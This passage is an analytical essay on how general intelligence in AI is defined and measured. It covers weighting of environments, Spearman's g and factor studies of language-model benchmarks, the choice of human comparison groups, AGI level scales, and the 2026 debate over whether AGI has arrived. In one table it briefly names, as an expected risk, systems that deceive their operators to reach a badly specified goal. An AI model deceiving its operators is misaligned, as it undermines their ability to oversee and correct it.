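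The limit holds only for a fixed "vocabulary", the finite set of basic facts from which the tasks are built. If a vocabulary contains a hundred distinctions of colour and two of smell, far more of its tasks will be about colour. Weighting every task equally then gives sight much more weight than smell, and a dog will do badly. Bennett can reply that the evaluator doesn't choose the vocabulary, because it describes a particular body or computer. That is a good reply for one system, and it makes the interpreter part of what we are measuring. But to compare a dog with a person, or two computers of different designs, somebody still has to choose a vocabulary that covers both.

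### What determines the weights

Leike and Hutter proved that the score depends on a prior weighting of environments, which someone chooses before seeing how any agent performs. They call this dependence "subjective", but whether the score also depends on anyone's values is determined by how that person chooses the weights.

Someone may choose weights because of a belief. Legg and Hutter's weights are also probabilities, and a person who thinks simple patterns are common in nature has a reason to use them that can be tested against evidence. Others may choose weights for convenience, as Legg and Veness did in using a simple machine, or because they share Legg and Hutter's scientific preference for simplicity.

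Even scientific considerations don't all favour the same weights. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, whereas the environments in the equation serve as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An evaluator who cares about deep expertise could fairly complain that the measure mostly tests easy problems. But the weights can't increase with complexity forever, because they have to add up to a finite total. Hibbard's solution was to limit the size of environments and describe them in an ordinary programming language with numbers, so that they would resemble the physical world. He concludes that a useful measure depends on how its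 weighting "abstracts from our world".

Practical and moral values enter when somebody chooses the weights or environments to suit what people care about. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, comes close to doing this. It uses the 2007 score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum from human-level AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, but describes this use as "not literal". Its working definition of superintelligence, which also sets a level of human performance to beat, refers to "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, it suggests restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest".

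They also acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest addressing this by training a system on as much data "from interesting sources" as possible. That may well be good engineering, but someone still has to judge which sources are interesting, just as someone has to judge which domains are "of interest" in Bostrom's definition.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish a strict restriction, which removes the other tasks, from a soft one, which only makes them less probable. They warn that the strict version would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. But it would help an evaluator compare two real machines, because it would exclude the environments that Leike and Hutter use to show that no agent is better than another in every environment. Those environments give a huge reward for an arbitrary move, and hardly anyone would call them tasks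 of human interest. Without them, one machine can again be better than another at every task on the list. A soft restriction would keep them with small weights, so there would always be some task on which the worse machine did better.

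## Whether a common factor makes the choice of tasks unimportant

Leike and Hutter could reverse any ranking because they were free to invent environments in which a capable agent fails. An evaluator who must choose among real tasks may not be able to do this. If people who do well at one mental task also tend to do well at the others, and the same is true of machines, then their ranking will be nearly the same on almost any broad set of tasks. An evaluator's values would still guide the choice of tasks, but the choice would hardly affect the ranking.

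### Spearman's general factor

This reply goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. According to *g factor (psychometrics)*, he observed in 1904 that children's results in seemingly unrelated school subjects correlated positively. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests. Even scores for repeating a string of digits and assembling a puzzle correlate slightly, at 0.14 in one set of results. The average across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

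Spearman's explanation was that every score has two parts:

$$x_i = a_i\,g + s_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a person's score on task *i*, *g* is their general ability, *a*ᵢ is the task's "loading", or how strongly the score depends on *g*, and *s*ᵢ is the part of the score specific to that task. In a long and varied test, the task-specific parts largely cancel out, while the contributions of *g* add up. Spearman concluded in 1927 that the surface content of a test makes little difference, as long as the tasks are mental and of several kinds. He called this the "indifference of the indicator".

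The arithmetic behind his claim doesn't depend on what *g* is. Suppose two evaluators each choose ten tasks, with none in common, and give every task the same spread of scores and the same weight. Every pair of tasks correlates at *r*, whether the two tasks come from the same set or from different sets. If each task has a variance of 1, each total has a variance of 10 + 90*r*, because the ten tasks contribute 1 each and the 90 ordered pairs contribute *r* each. The covariance of the two totals is 100*r*, from the 100 pairs that take one task from each set. The correlation between the totals is therefore

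$$\frac{100r}{10+90r} = \frac{r}{r+0.1(1-r)}$$

| Correlation between tasks (*r*) | Totals of 2 tasks each | Totals of 10 tasks each | Totals of 50 tasks each | Pairs of test-takers that the 10-task totals put in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.85 | About 1 in 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.96 | About 1 in 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 | About 1 in 9 |

The last column assumes that the totals follow a bell curve. At the human average, two ten-task totals would correlate at about 0.9, even though the evaluators share no tasks. Most pairs that the evaluators rank in opposite orders will have similar totals, so the evaluators would rarely disagree about who is brilliant and who is struggling, but would disagree more often about which of two strong candidates is better.

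The formula also assumes that tasks correlate as strongly between the two sets as within each set. If the correlation is 0.6 within each set but only 0.3 between them, the totals correlate at 30/64, or 0.47. Each evaluator's test would be coherent, but the two tests would give quite different rankings. The reply therefore depends on how strongly one evaluator's tasks correlate with those chosen by an evaluator with different priorities.

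### One *g* from three sets of tests

For the tests that psychologists use, different batteries give nearly the same general factor. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) studied 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart or members of their families. The participants took 42 tests in three batteries, which different psychologists had designed with different ideas about the structure of ability. One battery leaned towards inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another towards non-verbal reasoning and patterns, and the third, Wechsler's, was fairly balanced. The batteries had no tasks in common. The researchers extracted a general factor from each, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

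*Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated this with five batteries. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) found strong correlations among the general factors of six children's tests, in five samples of 83 to 200 participants.

These are correlations between estimated factors, from which the statistical model has removed what is specific to each test. But Odermatt, Schweizer and Grob note that earlier comparisons of people's actual overall scores on different batteries found only limited agreement for individuals, so someone can appear noticeably more intelligent on one respectable test than on another. An evaluator judging a single machine faces the same problem. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, since abilities such as memory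 span appear consistently across batteries.

They left out one battery's test of aesthetic judgement because they judged it "not directly relevant to cognitive ability", a choice that bears directly on the dispute about values. Leaving out a single test can't explain correlations of 0.99. But their result concerns tasks that psychologists already regard as cognitive, so it can't show whether psychologists drew that boundary in the right place.

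### What the factor leaves open

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is "what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow definition from which research could start, though people often quote it as an admission of defeat. Johnson and colleagues improved on it by showing that different tests measure largely the same thing. Correlations between tests can't show whether that thing is what people admire when they call someone intelligent, which is the old question about thick concepts (those that both describe and evaluate).

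Correlations also don't show that a single ability causes the scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would reproduce a table of correlations, but different mechanisms can produce the same table. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson supposed that each test draws on many separate influences. If there were 100 small, independent influences and each test drew on 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25 and correlate at about 0.5, close to the human average, even though nobody had a general ability. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) quotes Thomson's list of such influences, which includes genes, pieces of information, practised skills and "little habits of thought". Thomson accepted factor analysis as a description and doubted only the causal claims based on it. Tredoux reports that Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, considered Thomson's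 theory too vague to be directly falsifiable.

An evaluator comparing two existing sets of tasks can ignore this argument, because the arithmetic uses only the correlations. The argument matters when someone adds a new kind of task or test-taker. If one ability lies behind all the scores, it should help with the new task too, but if the scores correlate because the tests happen to draw on overlapping knowledge and habits, the agreement will extend only to tasks that draw on that same knowledge and those same habits.

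### Sorting in Liberia and medicine in Kenya

Michael Cole, John Gay, Joseph Glick and Donald Sharp studied reasoning and memory among the Kpelle, a farming people in Liberia, and published their results in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (1971). In one task they showed adults 20 familiar objects from four categories (foods, clothes, tools and cooking utensils) and asked them to put together the things that belonged together. The researchers expected four piles, but many of the adults paired things that people use together, such as a knife and the orange it cuts. Glick later wrote that these adults said a wise man would do it this way, and that they sorted the objects into the four categories when an experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it.

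This is a telling anecdote, though not a controlled result. Western tests give credit for sorting by category, so "an orange and a banana are both fruit" scores higher than "you can eat them". A Kpelle farmer marked by that standard would have lost points for giving the answer he thought more intelligent, even though he was able to give the other.

In 2001, Robert Sternberg and colleagues reported a study that tested these correlations among 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya, where families treat many illnesses with herbal medicines. In one test, the researchers described a sick person's symptoms and asked which remedies would help. They also gave the children tests of pattern reasoning and vocabulary, and measured their achievement at school. Scores on the medicine test were almost unrelated to some of the academic measures and negatively related to others, even after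 the researchers controlled for families' socioeconomic status. Sternberg's explanation was that families who expected a child to stay in the village saw little point in school and put more effort into teaching practical skills. Where the correlation is negative, an evaluator who cares about treating illness and one who cares about school will tend to rank the children in opposite orders.

Defenders of *g* have good replies. Eighty-five children in one village are a small sample, and a test of herbal remedies measures knowledge that some children had far more chance to pick up than others. In a 2003 critique of Sternberg's theory, Linda Gottfredson argued that his tests of practical intelligence captured specific knowledge gained from experience, and that he had little evidence of a separate general ability. A sorting task that people interpret in different ways is a poor indicator of *g*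 among the Kpelle, and under Spearman's principle the examiner can use a better one. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham later collected 97 sets of test results from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor in nearly all of them, so positive correlations among mental tests are not just a Western peculiarity.

But these replies narrow the claim. If *g* appears only when everyone has had a similar chance to learn the material, the choice of tasks is unimportant only among tasks to which test-takers have had similar exposure. Johnson and colleagues mention the possibility that their tests assess abilities for which exposure varies little. Schooling and reading may contribute a good deal to the *g* they measured, since the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a pattern test that many people regard as the purest measure of *g*, had a loading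 of 0.67. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between a general factor from cognitive tests and one from school achievement tests, which is high but well below the near-perfect correlation between the *g* factors of different intelligence tests.

With machines, exposure is never a matter of luck or of family circumstances. Developers decide what a model learns.

### One factor in language models

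Ilić and Gignac did the best-known study of this kind on machines. They took the scores of 3,862 language models from a public website in March 2024, removed near-duplicates, which left 591, and compared results on 12 tests in areas such as school mathematics, history, law and common sense. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, far above the human figure. One general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. If the formula holds, total scores on two sets of ten tasks would correlate at 0.96.

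Several 2026 studies found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete results for only 19 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard and counted each setting of a model separately.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
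|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (with settings counted separately) | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. These were roughly reasoning, comprehension and text prediction. Together they explained 82 per cent of the variance between models, and the largest explained only 33 per cent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variance in a large collection of benchmarks to one component. The studies used different methods and samples, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but models that do well on one popular benchmark usually do well on the others.

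Zhu also tested whether benchmarks of paid work, including GDPval, measure something that academic benchmarks do not, and found that they did not form a separate factor. A single average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in a held-out paid-work benchmark, and a three-factor summary raised this only to 81 per cent. This supports Spearman's principle. An evaluator who cares about work and one who cares about science can mostly use each other's tests to rank current models roughly.

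### How much of the factor comes from age, size and training

If you give children aged four to sixteen a reading test, a running race and a general-knowledge quiz, the results will correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. If you test only ten-year-olds, much of the correlation will disappear. Samples of language models are like the mixed-age group. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' ranks on different benchmarks, but it cautions that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a proxy for model scale.

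Adjusting for age and size weakens the common factor but doesn't remove it. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share of variance explained by one component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to rule out no change. Zhu reports that Kearns's adjustment for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. For two sets of ten tasks, that would lower the correlation between their total scores only from 0.95 to 0.90.

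The remaining agreement may come from how the models work or from what their developers choose to improve. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

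Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, which it calls "Claudiness". Models high on this component are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on software, and the improvement apparently did not spread to mathematics by itself. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the gap in mathematics may have been closing by May 2026. This could mean that skill spreads eventually, or that Anthropic began to work on mathematics. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they don't know what data Anthropic trained the models on.

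In the contingent world, the common factor is partly a product of people's priorities. Scores on coding, science and office work would rise together because companies train models for all three, expecting to sell them, much as a school that drops music may improve its results in all its examined subjects. An evaluator could choose freely among the tasks that developers care about and get similar rankings. But the correlations would give her no information about tasks for which nobody had trained a model, which are the ones that critics of the usual benchmarks most want to add.

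The choice of benchmarks can strengthen the factor too. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and they admit that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the result. They also dropped some questions on which better models did not do better, which is normal in test design but makes the remaining scores more likely to agree. Burnell and colleagues included several direct measures of how well a model predicts text, and those tasks formed a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong common factor as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing, and offers new tests of basic cognitive skills as a remedy. If one factor explains a high percentage of the variation in scores, the reason may therefore be that models are general or that the tests are similar.

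### Uneven profiles

Models' different strengths matter more when an evaluator compares models of similar overall ability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 51 models on benchmarks meant to test understanding of the physical world and attributed about half of the agreement between benchmarks to general capability. Scores on a benchmark of spatial reasoning from video had almost zero correlation with scores on a benchmark of perception across several images. Among models of equal general capability, the correlation was −0.36, so models better at one tended to be worse at the other.

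Krakauer reports a similar trade-off, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing this component amounts to subtracting each model's overall level, so its remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests of equal importance, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. He also finds that the common factor weakened during 2024 as developers began to specialise. This is plausible, but he had only seven models in each period.

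Even a perfect correlation would leave a larger gap in the argument, because it would show how models rank but not how well they perform. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could rank every model identically, even though the best models of October 2025 succeeded at nearly half of the tasks in the first and almost none in the second. To judge whether a machine is *generally intelligent*, and not just more intelligent than last year's, an evaluator needs to know how well it does each kind of task. In 2024 Gignac and another co-author proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations itself, whatever the level of performance. By that definition a collection of weak models could have it, which is consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence" but is not what most people are arguing about. Ilić and Gignac describe the proposal but call their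 own factor "artificial general ability", partly because their tests covered too narrow a range.

The common factor helps least when evaluators compare machines with people, because a factor that ranks models well may not rank models and people together. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to place nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scale as the models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single score can reproduce both rankings, so the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy in order to fit everyone on one scale.

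They then put those benchmarks back and used four scales instead of one. By the end of August 2026 the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge but still behind experts on abstract puzzles. The exact positions are uncertain, because the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the opposite profiles of people and models also appear in the raw scores, so they don't depend on the statistical model. An evaluator who leaves out the eight easy benchmarks will therefore rank machines higher relative to people than one who keeps them.

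## Choosing the humans to compare with and the level that counts

Two evaluators who agree on every task and every score can still disagree about whether a machine has reached the human level, because they may compare it with different people. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on a short creativity test. The test-taker names ten words as different in meaning as possible, and a program calculates how far apart the meanings are. GPT-4, a model from 2023, averaged 85.6 at its best setting, higher than 72 per cent of the people.

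A system could be called superhuman if it beats everyone in the comparison group, human-level if it beats only some of them, and below human if it beats no one. By these definitions, the same GPT-4 score can be superhuman, human-level, or below human, depending on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Share of the group that GPT-4 beats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring half of the sample | 100% | Superhuman |
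| Whole sample | 72% | Human-level |
| Top quarter of the sample | 0% | Below human |

Each comparison would suit some evaluators. A company that sells a brainstorming tool to people who struggle for ideas would care about the lower half, and an advertising agency that hires only very inventive people would care about the top quarter. The agency might also notice that GPT-4 used the word "microscope" in 70 per cent of its lists in the main comparison, while the people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs. The test scores each list separately, so repeating a word across lists doesn't lower the score.

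### Who belongs in the sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that machines be compared with people on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would like to cover the full range of human ability, but they set this minimum because they also want to predict how machines will do at real-world tasks, which often need knowledge people learn in school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, sets a similar standard, the "well-educated adult".

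Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would compare machines with everybody on Earth. They complain that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students or online workers. Nobody can test the whole world, so they take questions from existing school and reasoning tests and ask a language model to estimate what share *p* of the world's population would answer each one correctly, allowing for age, education, language and forgetting. The difficulty of the question is then

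$$L = -\log_B p$$

If *B* is 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer has a difficulty of 2, and one that one in a thousand could answer has a difficulty of 3. Romero and colleagues checked the method by predicting the results of whole samples from those of subgroups, and the errors were small for the best versions. But the check can't cover the people the method was designed to include, those who appear in none of the data.

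Comparing an AI system with people worldwide instead of school leavers lowers the standard it must meet in algebra, which many adults never studied, but might raise the standard for growing cassava.

The word "expert" is just as vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers to give the number and qualifications of any people they used for comparison, because readers otherwise can't tell what kind of expert the model matched. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, describes its 24 experts in some detail. At least two of them attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the "expert baseline".

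That baseline is higher than it sounds. If two equally able experts attempt a task, a machine exactly as able as each of them has only a one-in-three chance of beating them both, so it would fall short of the baseline on about two tasks in three. The baseline is reasonable for finding out whether machines improve on the best human work available, but a laboratory that wants to know whether a machine could replace one researcher should compare it with one researcher at a time.

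### Levels and percentiles

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by the percentage of people they outperform. It separates narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones, which must reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | Risks they expect from general systems |
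|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | Misuse by people, badly done tasks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Misuse by people, badly done tasks |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Job losses and economic disruption |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | Systems that deceive their operators to reach a badly specified goal |
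| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | The same, and a large military advantage for the first country to have one |

A general system at level 5 is a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues think that level 2 fits most earlier ideas of AGI best, but that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. They don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, but they expect it to be very high and below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too.

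Because the table specifies "skilled" adults, Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without that limit, a machine that knew three words of Welsh would beat the median adult in the world, who reads no Welsh, even though it would be far below the median Welsh reader.

Later writers have borrowed the scale but changed the word "skilled", in opposite directions. Genewein and colleagues omit it, placing AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equating this with level 2. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, require AGI to reach the level of 99 per cent of human *experts*, and cite level 4. A machine that matched the ordinary office worker at most tasks could be AGI by the first standard and very far from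 it by the second.

### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence much higher than level 5. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of skilled work. The system should also be at least ten times faster, so it would have at most a year.

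The experts in this comparison may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a fixed date, the human level would rise as people acquired better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it, which experts with 2010 technology could not do in ten years.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. A chess program would meet this standard for chess once a grandmaster's advice no longer improved its play. They reject this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it may set the bar considerably higher, since people might go on adding something to very powerful systems for a long time. They also think it encourages the mistaken idea that people would no longer be needed. Even if people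 could add nothing to the machine's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. This second objection is about how readers would interpret the definition, so a different name might resolve it.

The two bars are far apart. A machine that beat every individual at nearly everything, but lost to a large research institute, would be a superintelligence by Morris and colleagues' definition but not by Genewein and colleagues'. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, however, that even a broad system at expert level would arguably be superintelligent in some sense.

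These bars suit different practical questions. An employer should compare a machine with whoever would otherwise do the job, so a machine that gives anaesthetics should be compared with people trained to give them, not with the median adult. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. A laboratory that worries about AI speeding up AI research has to watch for a machine that can do a junior researcher's work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat this capability as high risk.

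The bar of tens of thousands of experts suits someone who asks whether human institutions could still outthink a machine, since governments and large companies can do things that no individual can. But it would be a poor trigger for safety rules, because Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks to begin at level 4. A government that waited for the higher bar might act too late.

### Definitions that most people would fail

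Even a median can be a demanding standard if a machine has to reach it everywhere. One of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. How many people have that profile? Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, roughly the average for human mental tests. We can model a person's score on faculty *i* as

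$$x_i = z_i - z_0$$

where the ten numbers *z*₁ to *z*₁₀ and the shared number *z*₀ all come independently from the same bell curve. The person is above the median on a faculty whenever its *z* is larger than *z*₀. All eleven numbers are equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that *z*₀ is the smallest, and the person is above the median on everything, is one in eleven.

About 91 per cent of people would therefore fail. If the standard were six faculties out of ten, 45 per cent would pass. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system in the 99th percentile on all ten, and under the same assumptions only about one person in 100,000 would match it. How many people meet a "median" or "99th percentile" standard depends as much on the number of faculties required as on the percentile.

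Other definitions set a level that no human meets. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as the ability to do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and grants that "No human has this type of intelligence". Critics of such definitions find it absurd that no person, or almost none, could meet them, since people are the standard example of general intelligence. They add that when the public hears AGI described as "human-level" and learns that machines are far from it, people wrongly conclude that machines are far from matching ordinary humans.

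Defenders reply that the term has long referred to machines that could transform or endanger the world, and that most people can't do the things that would make a machine that powerful. Both sides have a point because they use the term for different purposes. A label that warns of upheaval can exclude most people without insulting them, as an airline pilot's licence does. But a machine's failure at tasks that most people also fail doesn't show that it lacks the *kind* of intelligence people have.

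### What people ask of each other

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes much of it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should treat machines the same way.

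Johnson, describing the commentary for the University of California, explains that it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle requires gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the top requires revolutionary discoveries. The four researchers think the best models have reached the lowest two. Most people never reach the second, yet we still consider them intelligent. In Eddy Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The researchers also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning because these would be profitable, and that we don't hold one another to such high standards.

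This is a good argument against denying that a machine is generally intelligent only because it can't do something that most people can't do either. Most published replies object instead to inferring general intelligence from behaviour.

In a comment on the Daily Nous page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that it is unfair to hold people and machines to different standards. A shopper can recognize real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. We already know that a stranger has a brain like ours and grew up as we did, so a short conversation is enough evidence of intelligence, but we lack this background knowledge about a machine. This is a strong reply to the comparison with individual people, and it would justify requiring *more* evidence in a machine's case. Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could be enough,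 because of the old puzzle about the gigantic list of replies.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can sufficiently explain what language models do, since engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, we credit people with intelligence because we have no such alternative explanation for their behaviour. This argument is less convincing, because a complete account of a person's neurons would not show that the person was unintelligent, and knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain why it gets one proof right and another wrong. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

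In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) says that the commentary's definition is circular, because it relies on "cognitive" tasks and people commonly use that word for tasks that require intelligence. This is a fair criticism, although an evaluator could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. Feser also says that the definition cannot distinguish intelligence from mimicry, and compares language models to stage magicians, whose tricks remain tricks however good they get. This comparison assumes what he needs to prove, since we know how a magician's effect differs from real magic, but people disagree about whether a machine that solves a new problem is only appearing to solve it.

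Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that the four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Their definition seems to include controlling a body if that is one of the cognitive tasks people perform.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence for AGI. They argue that high benchmark scores don't show that a system is reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In one study they cite, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence and the models did not. They also play down proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had stayed unsolved because they were obscure. That objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes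 problem, which is famous. Their point about confidence still holds, though, because a machine can solve a famous problem and still be too sure of its judgments about news sources when the evidence is weak.

### Raising and lowering the bar

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse people who announce AGI of weakening the term. More often, people are accused of raising the standard for intelligence as machines improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that people treated chess as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, then gave it much less weight. Hardly anyone noticed when GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, although Johnson reports that judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we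 downgrade each ability once machines acquire it, so that we can still regard real intelligence as ours.

People may do this, but giving up a test after a machine passes it can also be right. A doctor who uses a symptom to diagnose a disease should stop when she learns that healthy people often have the symptom too. Chess was a similar proxy. People expected that a machine would need broad abilities to play well, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

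One way to tell a correction from an evasion is to ask whether the critic named the missing ability before machines passed the old test. Philosophers described the giant list of answers long before any machine could hold a conversation, so those who rejected the Turing test for that reason were not making excuses in 2025. Marcus also named missing abilities in advance. Morris and colleagues list five tasks he proposed in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Machines can now do the last. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. They also mention the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another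 in under two weeks, though Marcus asked for a program without bugs, which most human teams could not promise. If Marcus dropped the list as machines worked through it, that would be evidence of evasion, but keeping to it and pointing to the cooking task would not be.

The test has two limits. Someone who lists enough requirements in advance will always have one that machines haven't met, so it also matters whether ordinary people could meet them. A late objection can still be correct. Few people predicted that a machine would analyse differential equations well and cite references badly, so few could have named that weakness beforehand. A critic who discovers such a weakness can commit to it as a criterion now and accept the result if machines overcome it.

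The same test applies to people who lower the bar, and Shane Legg does well on it. Morris and colleagues report that in 2001 he described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and in 2026 he and his coauthors set the bar at the median. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to an older and stricter meaning, but one of their main sources, Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, describes intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no level.

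### A vague edge

Eddy Chen and his co-authors accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but they say we can still recognise clear cases, since a person has it and a pocket calculator doesn't. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar point in June 2026 by comparing progress towards AGI to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area. Nobody can name the exact spot where the Bay Area begins, but it exists, and drivers can tell they are getting closer to it. Words like "bald", "adult" and "rich" are meaningful without an exact threshold, so the lack of one doesn't make "AGI" meaningless.

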